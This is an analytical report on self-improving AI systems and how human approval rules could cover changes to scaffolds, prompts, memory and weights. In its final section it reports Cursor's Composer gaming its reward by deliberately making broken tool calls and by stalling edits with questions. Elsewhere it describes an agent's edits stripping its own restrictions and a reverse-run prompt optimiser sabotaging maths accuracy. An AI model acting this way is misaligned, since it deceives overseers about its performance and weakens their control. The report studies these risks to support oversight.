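The agents began at 0 because their answers were in the wrong format, so part of that gain came from fixing the format. When the researchers started from a competent human-designed grader, 200 rounds raised its accuracy on the full benchmark only from 56.1% to 60.1%. The transferred hyperagents' head start also mattered less over time. After 200 rounds they reached 64% and fresh ones 61%, again not a significant difference. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The underlying models, the tasks and the evaluation stayed fixed.

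The model may be frozen only temporarily. Zhang, Hu and colleagues froze it largely because training is expensive, and they name an agent that rewrites its own training script as a future step. Sakana AI has founded a laboratory for recursive self-improvement. According to Riethmüller's *AIs that program themselves*, its aims include systems that optimise their own architecture, training and evaluation.

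### Whether the weights already had the ability

A sceptic could accept all these scores and still deny that any agent gained an ability. The weights didn't change, so on this view the model could already have solved those problems, and the new scaffold only removed obstacles. Some of the DGM's results fit this view. On SWE-bench, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored a point lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original scaffold but 9.5 points higher in the evolved one. The original scaffold was evidently limiting performance, and removing that limit accounts for a good part of the gain.

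*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) puts the objection in mathematical terms. It treats the frozen model, the code repositories and the test feedback as fixed resources. A single unchanging program with the same resources could then simulate the whole archive and every edit in it. On this account, self-editing doesn't enlarge the set of problems that the system can solve in principle. But the argument doesn't cover cost or time, so it is compatible with an agent's score rising from 20% to 50% in two weeks.

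Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, assume that frozen weights impose a ceiling and ask what can happen below it. Let V₀ be the agent's initial quality on a scale from 0 to 1, η_t its gain in round t, and V*(W) the best quality that any scaffold can get out of the weights W. Then:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ V*(W) − V₀

The gains must therefore eventually shrink towards zero, but the algebra doesn't show when. An agent that can rewrite its own tools may level off for a while, then improve quickly when a new tool makes further changes possible. The data from Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues can't settle whether this happens. In a test of repeated revision, Claude Sonnet's average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.029, but the changes that human programmers made before AI tools existed tailed off in a similar way. They propose an experiment that would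 give better evidence, but have not run it. It would hold the model fixed, let the agent first run tests, then also search code, then also write and keep tools, and check whether each addition lets it solve problems that it previously could not solve in many attempts.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether evolving a scaffold (or "harness", meaning everything around the model) achieves more than using the same budget for extra attempts with the old one. The DGM experiments lack this comparison, since their baselines are other searches and human-designed agents.

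As the sceptic would expect, repeated attempts beat scaffold evolution on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Three models averaged 68.2% with a simple scaffold and one attempt. The average rose to 72.3% when each model made five attempts and chose its own best answer, but was 67.4% after five rounds of scaffold evolution. Access to the tests helped both methods, but the best of five plain attempts still reached 82.0%, against 79.0% for the best of five with evolving scaffolds. Wang and colleagues also evolved scaffolds on 45 of the tasks, used 10 more to select the best one, and tested it on the remaining 34, where the average was 63.2% both before and after evolution. This is a reason for caution about any result, including the Polyglot scores above, in which the search and the final test draw on the same benchmark.

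Unfamiliar games gave the opposite result. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent must work out a game's rules and goal by playing it, and is scored on how efficiently it plays compared with a human. Wang and colleagues allowed 2,000 actions per game. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 when it could only revise its play and 77.5 when it could also rewrite its scaffold. GPT-5.6 Terra's average rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Part of the gain came from saved notes, but tools and reusable routines added another 18.2 points for Claude and 12.3 for GPT-5.6 Terra. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 100 with the fully editable scaffold and at most 11.8 in any other setup. The gains were smaller on five long simulation games, from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4.

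The objection holds up well where a capable model already knows the kind of work and extra attempts help as much as a new scaffold. It is weak on long, unfamiliar tasks, where agents that wrote their own tools did far better on an equal budget. Each tool served only one game, though, so the experiment shows adaptation, not a general rise in ability. A sceptic could still reply that a model able to write the tool had the ability all along, but that is true of anything a frozen model does, so it doesn't help predict what the next scaffold will make possible.

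### What an approver should make of it

A reviewer has to judge what a system will do when it runs, and the running system includes the scaffold. Suppose a reviewer approved the Qwen weights after the model scored 50.8% in testing. If the sceptic is right, those weights were already capable of scoring 93.3%, so the reviewer approved a more capable model than the test showed. The objection is a good reason to test weights with the strongest scaffold available, but it doesn't justify exempting later scaffolds, because the test becomes outdated as soon as a person or a program finds a better one. One approval could cover all later scaffolds only if the reviewer knew the ceiling V*(W), which nobody knows how to measure.

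Human engineers can reach the same result as the DGM. OpenHands, an open-source agent that people designed, solved 51.0% of the 200 SWE-bench tasks, and the best DGM agent solved 50.0% with the same Claude model. The Beijing wording requires approval for the DGM agent's scaffold but not for OpenHands's. That difference is hard to defend based on the finished agents alone, because two agents with the same model and the same abilities can do much the same harm. A rule about capability should require approval for both or neither.

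There are reasons to require approval for starting a loop like the DGM's, whatever the score of the agent it produces. A human engineer who writes a scaffold can usually explain why it works, although this counts for less now that AI writes so much of the code. Releasing a version of OpenHands also doesn't start the next revision, whereas in the DGM each new agent may become the editor of the next, and the version with a fixed editor did worse. An agent's edits may also remove its own restrictions. The approval would have to specify the budget and list the parts that the loop may not edit, which for the DGM were the model, the tests, the archive and the choice of parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues have already run preliminary experiments in which agents improve the rule for choosing parents, and a developer who took that rule off the list would need to ask for approval again.

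At the scale of these experiments, a person could also have reviewed every edit for approval. The DGM's second step produces a written proposal before any code changes, and 80 proposals in two weeks is about six a day, which one person could read. But that person could not have told from the proposals or the test scores that the edits at iterations 4 and 56, which both made the agent worse, would lead to the best agent of the run.

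## Agents that improve their own prompts and memory

An agent can also improve without changing any code, by rewriting its prompt and memory. Researchers have found ways to improve both automatically, and several products now let agents save notes and instructions for themselves.

### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a program that improves an AI system's prompts while the weights stay frozen. It starts with a simple prompt and a set of training tasks, and reserves some of the tasks for comparing candidate prompts. Each round has five steps:

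1. **Choice.** The program picks one prompt from its pool of candidates.
2. **Trial.** The system attempts a few training tasks with that prompt. The program records the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any text that the scoring produces, such as a compiler's error message.
3. **Reflection.** A model reads the prompt, the record and the scores, works out in words which instructions helped or hurt, and writes a new version.
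4. **Second trial.** The system attempts the same tasks with the new prompt. If the score doesn't rise, the program discards the new version.
5. **Comparison.** A prompt that did better joins the pool, and the program tests it on all the reserved tasks.

The first step keeps the pool of prompts varied. For each reserved task, the program records which prompt scores best. It ignores any prompt that another one equals or beats on every task, then picks from the rest at random, with odds proportional to the number of tasks on which each prompt scores best. A prompt that is best on only one task in ten is still picked occasionally. This method averaged 61.3 on four benchmarks, compared with 54.9 when the program always edited the best prompt so far. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive of agents gave it a similar advantage.

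One of the prompts that GEPA improved is for the second search in a system that answers questions by searching twice. The original prompt was a single line naming the inputs and the output. The final version is about a page long and explains that the first search usually covers only one part of the question, so the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish and the question is about the whole region, the system should search for the region.

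### Two routes to the same result

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model attempt each task several times and adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Both methods started from the same small open model, Qwen3 8B, and the same tasks. GRPO used 24,000 trial runs on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Original score | After GRPO | After GEPA | GEPA's trial runs |
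|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using another model without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
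| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA did better than reinforcement learning on five of the six benchmarks and worse on AIME-2025, which has only 30 problems. It used most of its trial runs to compare candidate prompts and needed only 79 to 737 runs on training tasks to find its best ones. The comparison doesn't show that prompts beat training in general, because the model is small and longer training might have closed the gap. Agrawal and colleagues note that other researchers have used up to hundreds of thousands of runs for this kind of reinforcement learning. The main comparison trained a small add-on to the weights, but training all the weights gave a similar result.

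Suppose a company wants its system to answer HotpotQA questions better, and an approval rule covers only changes to the weights. The company would need approval to train the weights with GRPO, which adds one point, but not to rewrite the prompt with GEPA, which adds 20. The rule also gives the company another reason to change the prompt, which already took fewer resources. For competition mathematics, the larger gain would need approval, but only because training happened to work better there.

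A rule that covers only changes to weights would also miss many of the people who make such improvements. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to raise the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2. OpenAI does not publish the model's weights and had no part in the change. Prompts also carry over between models more easily than some scaffolds do. Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0 without further work, so one company can gain another's improvement by copying its prompts.

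Approval of a prompt has to rest on tests as well as on reading. In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, looking for additions that would make GPT-5 Mini worse at competition mathematics without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt kept the original instructions and added remarks about honey, the Nile and the sleep of dolphins. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder for the answer instead of an answer. A reviewer could have read the whole prompt in a few seconds and seen nothing wrong with it. This weakens one possible defense of a weights-only rule, which is that prompts need less supervision because humans can read them but can't read weights.

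### Notes that grow with each task

GEPA produces a finished prompt, whereas Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) keeps a growing "playbook" of notes (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). ACE divides the work among three roles. A Generator attempts tasks and marks which existing notes helped or misled it. A Reflector draws lessons from the attempts. A Curator turns the lessons into short new entries, and an ordinary program merges these into the playbook and removes duplicates. Each entry holds one strategy, concept or common mistake, with a count of how often it has helped or harmed.

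The small entries prevent a failure that the researchers call context collapse. In an earlier system, a model rewrote all its notes after each task. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes.

ACE beat competing methods by an average of 10.6 percentage points on agent tasks and 8.6 on finance. Its gains over the unaided model were larger. On AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated email, file and other applications, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4 without ACE and 59.4 with it. The same model filled all three roles, so the lessons did not come from a stronger one. When the Reflector could not see the correct answers and relied on signs such as whether a program ran, the average was still 57.2.

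Finance tasks give an agent fewer signs of whether its answers are right. With correct answers available, ACE raised the average score on two financial benchmarks from 69.1% to 81.9%. Without them, an agent that updated its notes as it worked scored 67.3% at labelling items in company accounts, while the unaided model scored 70.7%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that misleading feedback can pollute the notes. An agent that saves everything it believes it has learned may therefore get worse, and a rule that covers only improvements would miss such changes.

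Approval also depends on when the agent writes its notes. In one version of ACE, the agent finishes its playbook before use, so a person could approve all of it. In the other, the playbook changes after every task. On AppWorld's harder tasks, an agent that started with prepared notes and kept updating them completed 66.0%, while one with a frozen playbook, prepared without correct answers, completed 54.4%. On the standard tasks, the updating agent completed 69.6% and the frozen one 75.0%. An approver who relied on tests of the frozen playbook would have underestimated the updating agent on the harder tasks and overestimated it on the standard ones.

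Even a finished playbook may be too long to review. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a successor to ACE that also evolves its method for managing the notes. ACE needed 4.8 times as many trial runs as the new system. The new system's playbooks ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens. The longest is about 65,000 words, which would take a person more than four hours to read.

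### What users see in current products

Hermes Agent, an assistant from Nous Research, keeps two small memory files, one about its working environment and one about its user. The agent edits these files itself and loads them into its prompt at the start of each session. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, the agent saves entries without asking by default. A background review may add more after a conversation turn, and the user then sees a short notice that memory has changed. Users can turn on a setting that requires their approval before an entry is saved. The agent then shows them the full entry or puts it in a queue, depending on where they are using the agent.

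Hermes also writes "skills", which are longer instructions for a kind of task. It may save one after working out a multi-step procedure, getting past an error or being corrected. Nous Research's *Skills System* explains that the agent also writes these without approval unless the user turns approval on. With approval on, every new skill, edit or deletion waits in a queue, where the user can compare the old and new text line by line. The user can also approve the whole queue with one command, without opening any of it.

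OpenClaw, another personal agent, separates writing a skill from putting it into use. According to OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* documentation, the agent first creates a proposal, which has no effect until it is applied. Before then, a scanner checks the text for security problems, and the program saves what it needs to undo the change. By default, the agent can apply its own proposal without a further prompt to the user, but the optional background review cannot apply the proposals it writes.

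If the user requires approval, the request shows the skill's name, a description of at most 160 bytes, the number of attached files and the length of the instructions. The user has to open the proposal to read the instructions, which can be up to 40,000 bytes long by default, so anyone who approves from the summary alone hasn't read them.

Anthropic sells a service for companies that run many agents, and it includes a process called dreaming that revises a whole memory at once. The agents write to memory as they work. According to Anthropic's *Dreams* documentation, Claude then reads the existing memory and up to 100 past sessions, and produces a new memory with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and new lessons added. The original stays intact, so a developer can examine the new memory and either attach it to future sessions or discard it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*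 (2026) also describes an automatic option, in which nobody reviews the changes first. It reports that agents at Harvey, which makes AI for legal work, completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming in the company's own tests. The announcement doesn't give the starting completion rate, and a sixfold rise would mean less if that rate was very low.

All three products let the customer choose whether to require human approval. On Hermes's default settings, an agent can learn a better way to do a job and start using it the next day without any human decision, which is a selling point of the product. On a broad reading of the Beijing wording, this is self-improvement without explicit approval.

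### Ordinary use or a software update

One argument against requiring approval for memory changes is their volume. The company imagined earlier would need about 42 people just to read its agents' notes, and much of what they read would be private. The user has also often supplied the information. If someone tells an agent that they prefer metric units, the saved note only spares them from repeating it, and asking them to approve the note would make them confirm what they just said. They could get the same effect by typing the preference into every new conversation, which nobody proposes to restrict.

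Some evidence also suggests that agents gain little from writing their own skills, which are instructions for doing tasks. O'Reilly's *Agent Skills Work* reports that self-written skills gave no average benefit in SkillsBench, a test of such instructions, with some models improving slightly and others getting worse. Models tended to write vague procedures or fail to recognize what specialist knowledge a task required. Practitioners object that the test had a fresh agent write the skill, which is not how experienced teams work. This objection has some merit, because GEPA and ACE revise their text based on real attempts, and both produced large gains.

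The opposing argument is that a saved procedure acts like a software update, because it changes how the agent works afterwards. OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* announcement gives a similar reason for reviewing skills: a user can ignore one bad answer, but a bad skill can become part of how the agent does later tasks. A skill may also include scripts, which are ordinary software. With a shared memory like Anthropic's, one new procedure can reach every agent a company runs. Software companies already review updates of this kind, even when there are hundreds a day.

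Defenders of free memory can reply that a note, unlike a bad software release, is easy to delete. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested a related assumption. An agent built on GPT-4.1 mini began with a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let the agent save memories from conversations in which users rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memories in place. Another model rated how strongly the decisive style showed in five difficult decisions, such as whether to release a security fix on incomplete information. The rating was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the shift that survived was therefore:

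(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

Reversing one visible change left about two-thirds of its effect in place, because the agent had meanwhile stored the new style elsewhere. The experiment was small, covering one family of models and five tasks. Users had also asked for quick answers, so the agent may have been following their wishes. Tallam did not test deleting the agent's memories, which might have removed the rest of the effect, but someone would have to know which ones to delete. Tallam points out that a reviewer can read what an agent has stored without knowing how strongly it will influence later decisions.

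The software comparison suggests a practical procedure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that developers test each new skill in isolation and then move it to a trial library, where a human decides whether it may enter the permanent one. A log records the time and author of every change. The guide also claims that an agent cannot exceed its original scope if its skills use only tools that a human has approved. That may hold for an agent whose only tool looks up train times, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent could run any terminal command, and a program that can do that can build most other tools.

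Reviewing skills one at a time can also miss pairs that are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, one skill might collect customer records into a file, and another might send the contents of a folder to an outside address. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of safeguards, describes a program called ChainGuard that checks a proposed skill against those already installed and blocks it if it would complete a harmful chain. A human reviewer would have to remember every installed skill to do the same.

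### Storing facts and storing procedures

One compromise would exempt facts from approval but require it for procedures. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) borrowed psychology's division of memory into memory of events, of facts and of how to do things. It called writing to the last kind "significantly riskier", because an agent could introduce faults or undermine its designers' intentions. But it was referring to the model's weights and the agent's code, whereas the procedures that agents now save as skills are mostly plain text. An early version of OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* documentation put facts and preferences in memory and reusable procedures in skills, as most products now do.

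*EvoAgent* (2026) describes an agent that saves what users explicitly say about themselves directly to their profile but can only propose skills, which users must confirm. Before confirming a proposal, the user sees every file that it would write. The program then applies exactly the version that the user saw.

In one of Nous Research's examples, the agent notes that a server runs a certain version of the Debian operating system. This is clearly a fact, and a manager doesn't need to approve it. A routine for releasing new software, with the checks to run at each stage, is clearly a procedure. If the agent leaves out a check, every later release will lack it, so a manager has good reason to read the routine first.

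Another of Nous Research's examples fits neither category. The agent should remember not to run Docker with "sudo", which grants administrator rights, because the user already belongs to the group that may run it. The first half is an instruction and the second half is a fact, but Nous Research files the whole entry under memory. If a rule required approval for the instruction, the agent could save the fact alone, and a capable model would infer the instruction from it next time. A developer could rephrase many procedures as facts, for example by changing "run the tests before release" to "releases fail when nobody has run the tests".

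Pure facts can also matter more than procedures. Nous Research recommends, as a model entry, a note that gives a test server's connection port and the location of its key. The note contains no instructions, but an agent that reads it knows how to get into the server. Users' preferences for quick answers may well have sustained the change of style in Tallam's experiment, and an exemption for facts would probably let such preferences through. The additions that ruined GPT-5 Mini's mathematics were all as innocuous as the length of the Nile.

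Psychology does not provide a sharper distinction between types of memory. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) notes that human memories of events, facts and skills interact and gradually turn into one another. ACE's playbooks mix strategies, concepts and warnings on the same page, so a reviewer who sorted the entries before deciding which to approve would still have to read all of them.

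The distinction is still useful for reducing the work. If one in 20 of the imaginary company's notes were a procedure, and each took five minutes to review, the job would need about 10 people instead of 42. But the agent can't do the sorting, because a mistaken label would let a procedure through unread. EvoAgent adds a second test, based on where the information came from, which is easier to check. The agent may save what the user said to the profile, but it needs the user's agreement to save a correction it inferred from several conversations. The Docker note would pass this test if it repeated the user's own words, but the location of a key that the agent found by itself would not. However, EvoAgent applies the test only to the profile. Its separate long-term memory also accepts notes from an automatic review of each session, without the user's confirmation.

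## Training on self-generated data and continual learning

A model can also train on its own notes, which moves their content from a file into its weights. Even the narrowest approval rule covers changes to the weights, so this should be an easy case. It becomes harder when a system updates its weights slightly many times a day, because no single update looks like a new model.

### How SEAL trains on its own notes

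Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe SEAL, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with one training loop inside another. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, about a bridge for example, and writes a list of statements that follow from it. An ordinary fine-tuning program then trains the model on the passage and the list. The tuned model has to answer questions about the bridge without seeing the passage, and its accuracy becomes the score of the list. If θ stands for the old weights, θ′ for the new ones and SE for the list, which the researchers call a self-edit, then:

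θ′ = fine-tune(θ, SE)

The outer loop teaches the model to write more useful lists. The model writes five lists for each of 50 passages, and the program trains and tests a copy of the model on each list three times. For each passage, it keeps the list with the best average score and discards the copies. Then it fine-tunes the original model on the 50 lists it kept, which makes similar lists more likely. One round takes 750 small training runs, or about six hours on two high-end graphics processors. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tested the result on 200 new passages with 974 questions.

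| Training material | Accuracy, one passage at a time | Accuracy, all 200 passages in one run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, after the outer loop (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped. Training on SEAL's notes raised accuracy to 47.0%, slightly higher than with notes from OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1. That difference is only about seven questions, too few to show that SEAL's notes were better, but they were at least about as good. The lead in the last column is more convincing. The model mostly gained stored knowledge, since it could already answer such questions when given the passage.

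In a second test the model also chose its training settings. Zweiger and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with about a billion weights, and puzzles from ARC, where a solver sees a few pairs of grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. For each puzzle the model decided whether to add rotated, flipped or resized examples, how fast to learn, how many times to go through the data and which parts of the text to learn from. It then trained with those settings and attempted the puzzle. Of 40 attempts on eight puzzles, 72.5% succeeded, compared with 20% before the outer loop and none when the model only saw the examples in its prompt. Settings worked out by human researchers succeeded every time. The researchers had picked puzzles that this model could solve with the right training, so the result is evidence that a model can learn to set up its own training, but little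 evidence of general skill at puzzles.

SEAL updates a model's weights in two ways that an approver might want to treat differently. An inner update stores facts about one topic, such as a particular bridge. The outer update makes the model better at every later inner update, which is much closer to the recursive self-improvement that people fear. But the outer update's training data consists only of 50 lists of harmless facts, so a reviewer who looked at the data would not see this effect.

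### What later updates erase

Fine-tuning on new material can destroy what a model learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Zweiger and colleagues gave SEAL a series of passages, kept every update and retested the model on the earlier passages each time. Its accuracy declined gradually but did not collapse. SEAL's reward depends only on the new passage, so nothing in its training discourages forgetting.

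SEAL's procedure did worse over a longer series of updates. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model on 100 passages in a row. With SEAL's procedure, accuracy averaged 13.7% just after each update, and accuracy on the earlier passages was 1.3% at the end. The model scored 28.2% before this training. Their own system, SCoL, has the model choose up to ten of its 28 layers to update for each passage and penalizes forgetting in its reward. SCoL reached 35.4% just after each update and retained 20.5% at the end. Always updating the last ten layers retained almost as much, 20.1%, so most of the protection probably comes from leaving the earlier layers unchanged.

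SCoL's retention is far better than SEAL's, but still below the 28.2% the model scored before any updates. The updates were improvements on average when measured one at a time, but after 100 of them the model knew less about the same passages than it did at the start. A developer who reported the sum of the individual gains would greatly overstate how good the final model was.

### Stronger results from 2026

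In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the whole cycle with a larger model and harder tasks. Their model, Qwen3.6-27B, carries out research projects in finance, robotics and pharmacy, designs how copies of itself divide each project, and judges the results. It makes 18 attempts at a project, ranks them in a tournament and trains on the best. The trained model then does all three jobs in the next round.

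On three new projects, outside judges (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) preferred the trained model's work to the original model's in 53.9% of decided comparisons after one round and 69.9% after two. Three projects are a small sample, and results on public benchmarks were mixed. The score on one set of scientific programming tasks rose from about 29% to 32%, while the score on command-line work fell from 37.3% to 35.2%, within the margin of error. The more striking change was that the model's agreement with the outside judges rose from 73% to 93%, although it had trained only on records of doing the projects. Someone who approved this training as research practice would also have unknowingly approved an improvement in the model's ability to judge the next round's training data.

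The amount of computation was too small to have alerted anyone. The first round of fine-tuning took less than 10^20 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per training token. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the 10^25 threshold in European law, though it excludes the computation used to generate the attempts.

Two experiments from November 2026 used no training. Zhang and Li (2026) tested SELFWRITE on Qwen3.8-27B in *Recursive Self-Editing*. The model inspects its own weights and writes a program that alters them directly. Eight separate sessions each produce one candidate edit, and an automatic test compares the candidates with the current version on 500 mathematics problems that the model cannot read. The best candidate becomes permanent if it beats the current version, and the edited model then writes the next edit. Over five rounds the score rose from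 73.95% to 76.45%, with gains of 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 percentage points. On another 500 problems that were not used to choose the edits, the score rose by only 1.45 points, from 76.30% to 77.75%.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. The 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5 made one edit to itself that raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems by 6.6 points. The edit shifted one setting by the same amount in many layers, after which fewer answers reached the length limit. The original model had sometimes found the right result and then repeated one sentence until it hit that limit, so part of the gain came from removing an obstacle, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Smaller models of the same family did not improve. The smallest made no edit, and the accuracy of one with nine billion weights fell from 47.5% to zero after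 it edited itself.

Fan and colleagues report rising accuracy over eight sessions. The system submitted an edit in three of them, but it started from the original weights each time, so each new edit replaced the previous one. SELFWRITE's edits did accumulate. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) extends the approach to agents that act in an environment and work on their own weights every night.

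These sessions run the model forward, as ordinary use does, and compute no training updates. A rule that covers "training runs" would not apply to them, but a rule that covers any change to the weights would.

### A product with new weights every few hours

Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, has changed the weights of commercial models at this pace since at least 2025. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how users' reactions train it. In a simplified version, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and loses 0.25 if the user rejects it, while showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

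0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor releases a version, collects users' reactions and uses them for the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor released it in September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In its account, Cursor mentions no test between training and release.

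By March 2026, as Daily Dose of Data Science notes, Cursor had described a similar process for Composer, its more capable model for longer programming tasks. A later version, Composer 2.5, rivals GPT-5.5 at coding for a lower price, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor can release an improved version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users. In a comparison of versions of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more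 often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%.

Cursor designed these tests to protect customers from a release that performs worse, so they don't look for the gains in capability that an approval rule is mainly about. A version that had suddenly become much better at breaking into computers would pass, as long as it still wrote good code.

### Many updates, no new model

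Composer's weights change with every release, so a weights-only rule should cover it. If the rule covers every change to the weights, Cursor could need approval up to 1,752 times a year for this model alone, with at most five hours for each decision. If it covers only new models, someone has to decide which of those versions count as new. The name can't be used to decide this, because it stayed "Composer 1.5" while the weights changed. A threshold on training computation wouldn't work either, because the training has no obvious end at which to add up the total.

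The natural compromise is to require approval only for large changes. Suppose a rule applies when one change raises capability by at least 10%, and a company releases a daily update that is 1% better than the one before. The rule never applies. The capability doubles after n days, where:

1.01^n = 2, so n = ln 2 / ln 1.01 ≈ 70

A system that improved by 1% a day on some measure would be about 38 times as capable on that measure after a year. If each of Composer's releases, five hours apart, brought a 1% gain, its capability would double after 70 releases, in less than 15 days.

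The example needs a measure that can double, such as the length of the tasks an agent can complete, rather than a test score that is already 74%. It also assumes that gains continue at the same rate, which none of these experiments has shown. SELFWRITE's four accepted edits improved its score by about 3.4% of the starting value, and nearly half of that came from the first edit. But even without a steady 1%, any series of gains can pass the rule if each one is small enough. For example, a gain of 2.50 points can pass a rule that applies at 2 points if it comes in steps of at most 1.20.

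A company could avoid an approval rule that applies only to large changes by splitting one large improvement into several releases. Developers also have good engineering reasons to work in small steps. Jackson and colleagues want a short cycle so that Composer learns from reactions to its current version. Older data would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Such a rule would therefore miss some products whose developers never tried to avoid it.

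### Measuring from the last approved version

The most direct remedy is to compare each new version with the last one that a human approved, instead of with yesterday's. The company keeps a copy of the approved version and tests both on the same tasks. With gains of 1% a day, a 10% trigger then applies on day 10, when the total gain reaches 10.5%. The table gives the result for other rates and the total gain that would build up between reviews held every 90 days.

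| Gain per day | Time to double | Day on which a cumulative 10% trigger applies | Capability after 90 days, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 278 days | 39 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5% | 139 days | 20 | 1.57 times |
| 1% | 70 days | 10 | 2.45 times |
| 2% | 35 days | 5 | 5.94 times |

A cumulative total is also easier to measure than a daily gain. If a model solves about half of 1,000 test tasks, its score has a margin of error of roughly three points, and a 1% improvement would raise it by only half a point. An ordinary test would therefore miss one day's progress but might detect ten days' worth.

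The company has to measure the total improvement separately, because the sum of reported gains can be too high or too low. SELFWRITE's gains were 2.50 points on the problems used to select the edits and 1.45 on the others, partly because luck tends to raise the score of the best of eight candidates. SCoL's updates helped at first but left the model worse off in the end. Fan and colleagues avoided both errors by comparing every submitted edit with the original weights on problems that had not been used in any session.

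However, each approval resets the count. If a capability grew 1% a day, a reviewer would face seven decisions in 70 days, each about a gain of roughly 10%, and nobody would ever decide whether the capability should double. If new versions were also compared with an older one, such as the version in use a year earlier, someone would have to make that decision. The company would then have to keep old versions working and have tests that are still hard enough to distinguish them from new ones.

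Even a perfect record of capability would miss changes in behaviour. Cursor found two such changes in Composer. The company had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid the penalty. Cursor then began counting such calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. A programming benchmark with complete instructions and nobody to answer questions might have shown no change.

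*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) measures drift directly by combining changes in the meaning, statistical distribution, structure and vocabulary of a model's output into a single index, with an alarm threshold of 0.44. The researchers had the small model Qwen3-8B improve its work on 189 tasks over up to 20 cycles. On questions about commonly misunderstood facts, the index averaged 0.354, below the alarm threshold, but the researchers still counted 91 cases of fabrication. A model can invent a fact without much change in its style, so a low index is weak evidence that its behaviour is sound. The paper also gives two incompatible figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks that settled within 20 cycles, so its results need caution.

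### Reviews on fixed dates

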